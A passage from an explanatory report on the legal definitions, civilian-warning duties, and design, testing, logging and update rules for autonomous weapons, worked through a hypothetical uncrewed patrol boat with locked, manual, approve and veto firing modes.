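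The CCW definition also depends on how a system is used, because it makes an exception for attacks in which people have determined the specific target or specific group of targets. The chair explained "group" much as the American directive does, as a particular formation rather than a class of objects. Norway's delegate gave the examples of a vehicle with a known licence plate and a convoy of tanks moving down a certain road. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a group in this sense, even if people had named all three.

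A patrol boat in manual mode seems to fit the exception whenever a sailor picks the target. But the chair also said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement, so a lawyer could argue that the boat still meets the definition. Whoever drafts the instrument in 2027 will have to settle whether it does.

Ireland also argued that the longer a weapon travels after people choose its target, the less reliable their assessment becomes, because civilians may have joined a targeted convoy in the meantime. Several states wanted the exception to depend also on the moment or circumstances of the attack. China objected that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that nobody can determine in advance when one will go off. A rule based on the moment of attack would therefore cover many old weapons that nobody calls autonomous.

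Directive 3000.09 would also require senior review of the patrol boats, even if their crews never used the switch. For defensive guns, however, the exemption from review depends on intended use. The same gun could be exempt as a supervised defence against missiles but need review as an automatic guard against people on a shore.

Capability is the better basis for deciding what testing, training and legal review a system needs, because all three have to happen before anyone uses a given mode. The navy would then have to test an automatic mode that it doesn't plan to use, though it can remove the mode if that seems wasteful. For judging a particular attack, the mode in use and the operator's actual part in the attack matter more.

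### Telling others

None of these instruments requires a marking or public notice of a weapon's autonomy level. The December CCW text calls for states to inform operators and commanders, and encourages voluntary exchanges of practices on legal reviews. Notice to civilians is not among the topics the chair listed from the final version, which range from human judgment to accountability. Under the American directive, an assigned official approves public-affairs guidance, but the Pentagon decides what to publish. States that endorse the Political Declaration commit to releasing appropriate information on how they carry it out, but that information could be limited to a description of training courses.

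IHL contains a general duty to warn. Additional Protocol I requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". The ICRC considers this customary law that binds every state. The United States and Turkey are not parties to the protocol, though the US military's law of war manual contains a similar duty.

The duty to warn civilians of an attack does not require an army to mention the autonomy level of its weapons. An army that tells residents to leave a district by nightfall has warned them, whether pilots or software will choose the targets.

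Autonomy makes it harder to warn civilians. A Harpy's crew doesn't know in advance which radar it will attack, so they can't warn only the people nearby. They could warn everyone in the search area, but a notice that covers a whole province for nine hours gives families little idea of where to go. A warning to stay away from air-defence radars would help them more, because it identifies what the Harpy attacks, but it would also alert the enemy, who could switch the radars off.

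The exception for circumstances is wide. Commanders may withhold a warning if the attack depends on surprise, as many attacks do, or if there is no time to give one. A Phalanx in automatic mode leaves a few seconds at most for a warning before it fires. But the ship's captain may have switched that mode on hours earlier, when there was time to alert nearby ships. Lawyers can dispute whether activating a weapon already counts as an attack, and whether the law requires a warning at that point depends partly on the answer.

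The protocol gives a fisherman near a patrol boat less protection than it gives civilians on land. Its detailed rules on attacks, including the duty to warn, protect civilians on land, but for operations at sea it requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. A warning will often be such a precaution, and the law on mines and the *Corfu Channel* judgment support this reading. The San Remo Manual adds that a navy which declares a special zone in wartime should publish its location, its duration and the restrictions inside it. The manual isn't a treaty, and this rule doesn't apply to a navy that patrols without declaring a zone. A navy at war would therefore probably have to warn fishing boats of the danger, but could keep secret whether a sailor or a computer decides to fire.

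## What must a design settle before fielding?

Current rules leave most of the details to the force that builds and uses a weapon. According to *Autonomy in Defence Systems* (Kuptel and Williams, 2014), a policy guide by NATO and several governments, the choice of which functions run by themselves, and how far operators can direct or cancel them, depends on trade-offs in the design, the mission, the surroundings and the law.

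### A patrol boat at an anchorage

Suppose a navy keeps supply ships in an anchorage with an entrance 1 km wide. An armed boat without a crew patrols the middle of the entrance, and an operator on shore supervises it by radio. The navy expects attacks by small, fast boats full of explosives, but fishing boats and harbour craft use the same water. The patrol boat has four modes:

| | Locked (default) | Manual | Approve | Veto |
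|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | A steel bolt blocks the gun | Operator picks the target, aims and fires | Boat picks a target and aims; operator approves or refuses | Boat picks a target, alerts the operator, and fires after five seconds unless the operator stops it |
| Who may raise the boat to this mode | Not applicable | Watch officer | Watch officer | Commander, with the watch officer confirming, and only from Approve |
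| Who may lower it from this mode | Not applicable | Any operator | Any operator | Watch officer or commander; any operator can stop a single shot |
| Firing without approval | Never | Never | Never | Only while all five conditions hold |
| Fallback if a condition fails | No change | No change | No change | Boat asks for approval |
| Fallback if the link is lost | Returns to its mooring | Locks the gun and returns | Locks the gun and returns | Locks the gun and returns |
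| Operator's screen | "Gun locked" | "Fires when you press" | "Fires if you approve" | "Fires unless you stop it" |
| Passing ships | Standing notice, plus a "gun locked" light if the operator allows it | Standing notice | Standing notice | Standing notice |

The standing notice to other craft states that the boat is armed, has no crew and may fire within 500 metres. It includes a request to stay 2 km away or call the shore station on channel 16.

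In Veto, the boat may fire without approval only while:

1. two independent navigation systems place it inside its patrol area;
2. less than 30 minutes have passed since the commander switched on Veto;
3. a craft within 500 metres matches the profile of an attack boat and is heading for the entrance at more than 30 knots;
4. no other craft is within 200 metres of that one;
5. the link has a delay of less than one second, and the operator has pressed a button in the past minute to confirm that someone is watching.

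The button is necessary because a link can work perfectly while the operator's chair is empty.

The boat starts in Locked after every restart, so a software crash can't leave it in a higher mode. It can lower its own level of autonomy but never raise it. These choices allow an attacker with a jammer to lock the gun. The navy can accept this risk if the supply ships have armed crews and a second radio link makes jamming harder. The choice would be much harder if the boat were the only defence.

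### Does the boat need Veto?

An attack boat at 40 knots covers about 20 metres a second. If a patrol boat recognises a group of attack boats at 2 km, 75 seconds pass before they come within 500 metres. An operator who needs 12 seconds per target can approve six in that time. The patrol boat holds fire on each approved target until it comes within 500 metres, and cancels the approval if the target slows down or turns away. The attackers need another 25 seconds to reach the patrol boat, in which a gun that takes four seconds per target can stop six of them. Automatic fire would add nothing, because the operator can approve as many targets as the gun can stop.

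Work supports such points of human review where they are feasible and useful, but opposes requiring them at every step. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions a few seconds before they strike. Supervising each one would take 40 operators. The patrol boat's operator has a much easier job, because the approvals happen when the boat couldn't fire anyway.

If fog prevents the boat from recognising attackers until they are 800 metres away, they reach it 40 seconds after recognition. In that time, one operator can approve three targets early enough for the gun to stop them, and two operators can approve five. Veto could stop all six, but fog also makes it harder for the boat to tell an attack boat from a pilot launch, or to notice a dinghy nearby. The mode would therefore be most useful in fog, when the boat is less able to check whether the conditions for using it are met.

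A second operator looks like the better choice for this anchorage. The navy might still want Veto if it can't staff two posts every night, but it would then have to pay for the extra testing.

### Testing each mode and each change

Five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations (2⁵), so with four modes there are 128 combinations of mode and conditions. The boat may fire without approval in only one of them, and testers have to show that it doesn't do so in the other 127. There are also 12 possible changes between modes (4 × 3). Testers have to confirm that the boat blocks the two the design forbids, from Locked or Manual straight to Veto.

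The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that the same system may run at different times with a human approving its actions, supervising it or absent. It calls for testing each arrangement, the changes between them, and cases in which the expected human doesn't act. For the patrol boat, testers might leave the operator's chair empty and check that automatic fire stops after a minute. They might also cut the link during the five-second veto period, or switch to a lower mode while the gun is turning towards a target.

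A system's surroundings add far more cases than its modes do. Weather, light, waves, other craft and enemy tactics all vary, and the guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. Twenty factors with three possible values each would give about 3.5 billion (3²⁰).

Nobody can test every case, so the guidebook recommends working in cycles. Testers first run huge numbers of cheap, simplified simulations to find where the system succeeds, where it fails and where the result is uncertain. They then use expensive, realistic tests mostly on the uncertain cases, because a test with a predictable result adds little evidence. If the realistic tests contradict the simulations, the testers correct the model and run the simulations again. Each cycle adds more of the system, from a single camera and its software up to the whole boat in a naval exercise.

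Testers have to run most encounters in simulation because trials at sea would take too long. To be 95% confident that the boat fires wrongly in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, they need about 3,000 encounters without a wrongful shot. Testing all 128 combinations to that standard takes 384,000 encounters. If each encounter lasts two minutes and the simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, one computer can finish in a little over five days. At sea, with ten encounters a day, testing a single combination would take 300 days.

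The simulator can run the same control software as the boat. Andreas Tolk, in the NATO volume that Williams and Scharre edited, recommends using this similarity for testing and for rehearsing a mission before deployment. But the simulated waves, glare and fishing boats are only models. Testers would not learn how the software reacts to a fisherman standing up to wave if the simulator never showed one.

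Testers can also choose their sea trials by combinatorial testing, which systematically covers the interactions between settings. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests, mentions this method. Eight well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings for the patrol boat, such as "Veto" with "link slow" or "link slow" with "other craft nearby". But some faults appear only when three settings coincide. The Patriot launch at Karbala required an automatic mode, a false missile track and a launcher at "ready" together, so tests that covered only pairs could have missed it. The navy should therefore simulate all 128 combinations and use the eight trials to check the simulator at sea.

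A separate safety monitor can reduce the evidence needed. It checks the main software while the system runs, blocks unsafe actions and puts the system into a safe state. If testers have validated the monitor, the Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the rest of the system, but it warns that the boundary between safe and unsafe is hard to define. On the patrol boat, the monitor could keep the bolt closed unless the mode and conditions allowed a shot. It would need its own sensors, because if it shared the main software's camera, errors in the camera's data would affect both.

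Tests must include the operators too. Under the manual, testers evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. Testers also withhold some test data from the developers, who could otherwise tune the software to pass. The manual doesn't yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. CNAS (2025) recommends that the office buying a system agree early with testers and operators on how to measure performance, because a system with good technical scores may not perform well in operations.

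Britain's main text is Joint Service Publication 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI that covers a system's whole life. IEEE 7001, an engineering standard, sets separate levels of transparency for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. That division suits the patrol boat because an operator, a fisherman and an investigator need to know different things about it.

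### A sign that follows the gun

The navy could give operators a separate switch for the "gun locked" light, but someone would eventually forget to use it. If the mode changes six times a day and operators forget the switch once in 100 changes, the light will be wrong about 22 times a year. If it stays on when the gun can fire, a harbour pilot might pass close to the gun, believing it is locked.

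The light should instead depend on a sensor that detects whether the bolt is closed, rather than on the computer's command to close it, because the bolt may have jammed. The operator's screen should use the same sensor. Before the Tornado shootdown, the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power with no sign of it in the cockpit. A screen that displays commands instead of results can hide the same kind of fault.

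A failed light must not make the boat look safe. Railway engineers likewise design signals to show "stop" after a fault. The patrol boat therefore lights a lamp to show "gun locked", and a dark lamp means that the standing notice still applies. If the lamp burns out, or two sensors on the bolt disagree, the light goes dark and the shore station receives an alert. A ship may then wait unnecessarily, but it won't approach because of a false message.

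The boat's broadcast warning can also fail. The painted warning would remain, but people can read it only at close range, so the shore station should broadcast the warning too. If both broadcasts fail, the boat could lose the use of Veto until one of them works again. Approve would remain available, so an enemy who silenced the broadcasts couldn't disarm the boat.

A clear sign also conflicts with concealment, since an attacker could wait for the "gun locked" light before rushing the entrance. The design therefore lets the operator turn the light off but not force it on. When a supply ship needs to pass, the operator locks the gun and allows the light, and a second boat covers the entrance. At other times the light can stay dark even if the gun is locked. Outsiders can't tell from a dark light whether the gun is locked, but they can rely on a lit one.

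If the link fails, the operator can't allow or forbid the light, so the navy has to decide in advance what the light will do. The best choice is for it to come on automatically, because the boat has to travel through harbour traffic to reach its mooring. This reveals little to anyone jamming the link, because they can see the boat leaving its post.

### Protecting and recording the mode

An intruder who could change the mode might be able to make the boat fire or leave the anchorage undefended. The boat should accept changes only from people whose identity it has verified, and switching on Veto should require two people. The main computer shouldn't be able to open the bolt alone, because corrupted software could then free the gun. Technicians could remove Veto from the boat before a patrol that doesn't need it. Lowering the mode needs fewer checks, because an operator may have to do it in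 seconds, but it still needs some.

Investigators need to be able to reconstruct what happened, including the weapon's mode, which published accounts of the Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns leave unclear. For every change of mode, the patrol boat should record:

- the time, the old mode and the new one;
- who or what started the change, and who confirmed it;
- the state of all five conditions and the delay on the link;
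- the software version;
- what the operator's screen and the outside light showed.

The boat should also record refused attempts to change its degree of autonomy, which may reveal a confused operator or an intruder. Since the boat may sink, it should send each entry ashore immediately.

In *Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control*, a review for the Australian defence department, Pilling (2015) calls for "blackbox" recordings of autonomous decisions and what led to them, with a time base from which investigators can work out cause and effect. Suppose an operator presses "stop" one second before the gun fires, but the boat's clock is three seconds slow. The combined records would show the shot two seconds before the order to stop. Investigators might then blame the operator for reacting too late, even though the boat had failed to act on the order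 or received it late.

According to Work, an inquiry into an unintended attack on civilians should consider possible causes including faulty design, inadequate tests, poor training, mistaken identification and hacking. A log of mode changes isn't enough to distinguish between all of these, so the boat should also store the camera images and the software's classification of each target, at least for the minutes around a shot.

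### When an update raises the level

A software update can make earlier tests irrelevant. Directive 3000.09, as the Department of Defense quotes it in the guidebook, requires testing after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work and to identify any new operating states. Testers must examine each new or revised state as the Pentagon's test director orders. If the update alters the state transition matrix, the table of which states can lead to which others, the whole system may need operational testing again.

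Suppose an update gives the patrol boat a fifth mode, in which it can keep firing after losing its link. The number of possible changes between modes rises from 12 to 20, and the number of combinations from 128 to 160. The navy also needs a new legal review, because its lawyers approved a boat that never fires without a supervisor. As Work points out, the legal review of a weapon is separate from its testing. The new mode might work as intended and still be unlawful in a crowded harbour.

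An update can also raise the level of autonomy without adding a mode. If it cuts the veto period from five seconds to one, the screen still reads "Fires unless you stop it", but few operators could react in time. If it lets Veto mode run for eight hours instead of 30 minutes, the commander's decision covers many more craft that nobody has seen yet. The navy should require a legal review whenever an update lets the boat do more before a person can stop it, even if the mode's name stays the same.

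Requiring a full review for every update would be a mistake. A correction to the fuel gauge doesn't affect who authorises a shot, and shorter tests can confirm that it hasn't changed anything else. A long queue for reviews could also delay urgent security repairs.

A system's surroundings can change while its software stays the same. If a new ferry route passes the entrance, a fast ferry might meet the third condition several times a day. The Department of Defense requires a monitoring plan to identify changes in a system's design or environment that may call for more testing. It also wants testers to help make it possible to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. In the patrol boat example, the commander could ban Veto until testers had tried it with ferries.

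### How many modes?

Every extra mode adds work. Going from four modes to eight raises the number of possible changes from one mode to another from 12 to 56. Operators have to remember what each mode does, under pressure and perhaps after months without using it. The Patriot and airliner accidents showed that people lose track of modes even when there are only a few. More modes also mean more combinations to test and more legal reviews.

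Coarse modes can force a commander to give the machine too much freedom or too little. If the patrol boat had only Locked and Veto, a commander who wanted any protection would have to allow automatic fire. Aegis crews avoid this problem by using separate settings for different kinds of target.

Crews may improvise if the available modes don't suit them. When commanders put Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown, they in effect created a new mode. Patriot already had a semi-automatic mode that could have provided an extra check, so adding more modes might not have prevented the second shootdown. Designers should ask commanders what they would do if no mode fitted, and test those workarounds along with the built-in modes.

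A common compromise is to give operators a few modes and let specialists adjust the details beforehand, as Captain Galluch's crew did with their grouped Aegis rules. The patrol boat's Veto mode could have one set of limits for the fishing season and another for a time of high alert. But "Veto" would then mean different things at different times, which could cause mode confusion. The screen would have to show which set was active, and testers would have to treat each set as a separate mode. Moving this work from operators to testers is sensible because testers have months to find a mistake that an operator might have only seconds to catch.

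The patrol boat could work with three modes. In both Manual and Approve, the gun fires only if the operator acts, so the navy could combine them by letting the operator reject the boat's proposed target and pick another. That would cut the number of possible mode changes from 12 to six and the number of combinations from 128 to 96. Veto has to stay separate from Approve, because in Veto the gun fires if the operator does nothing.
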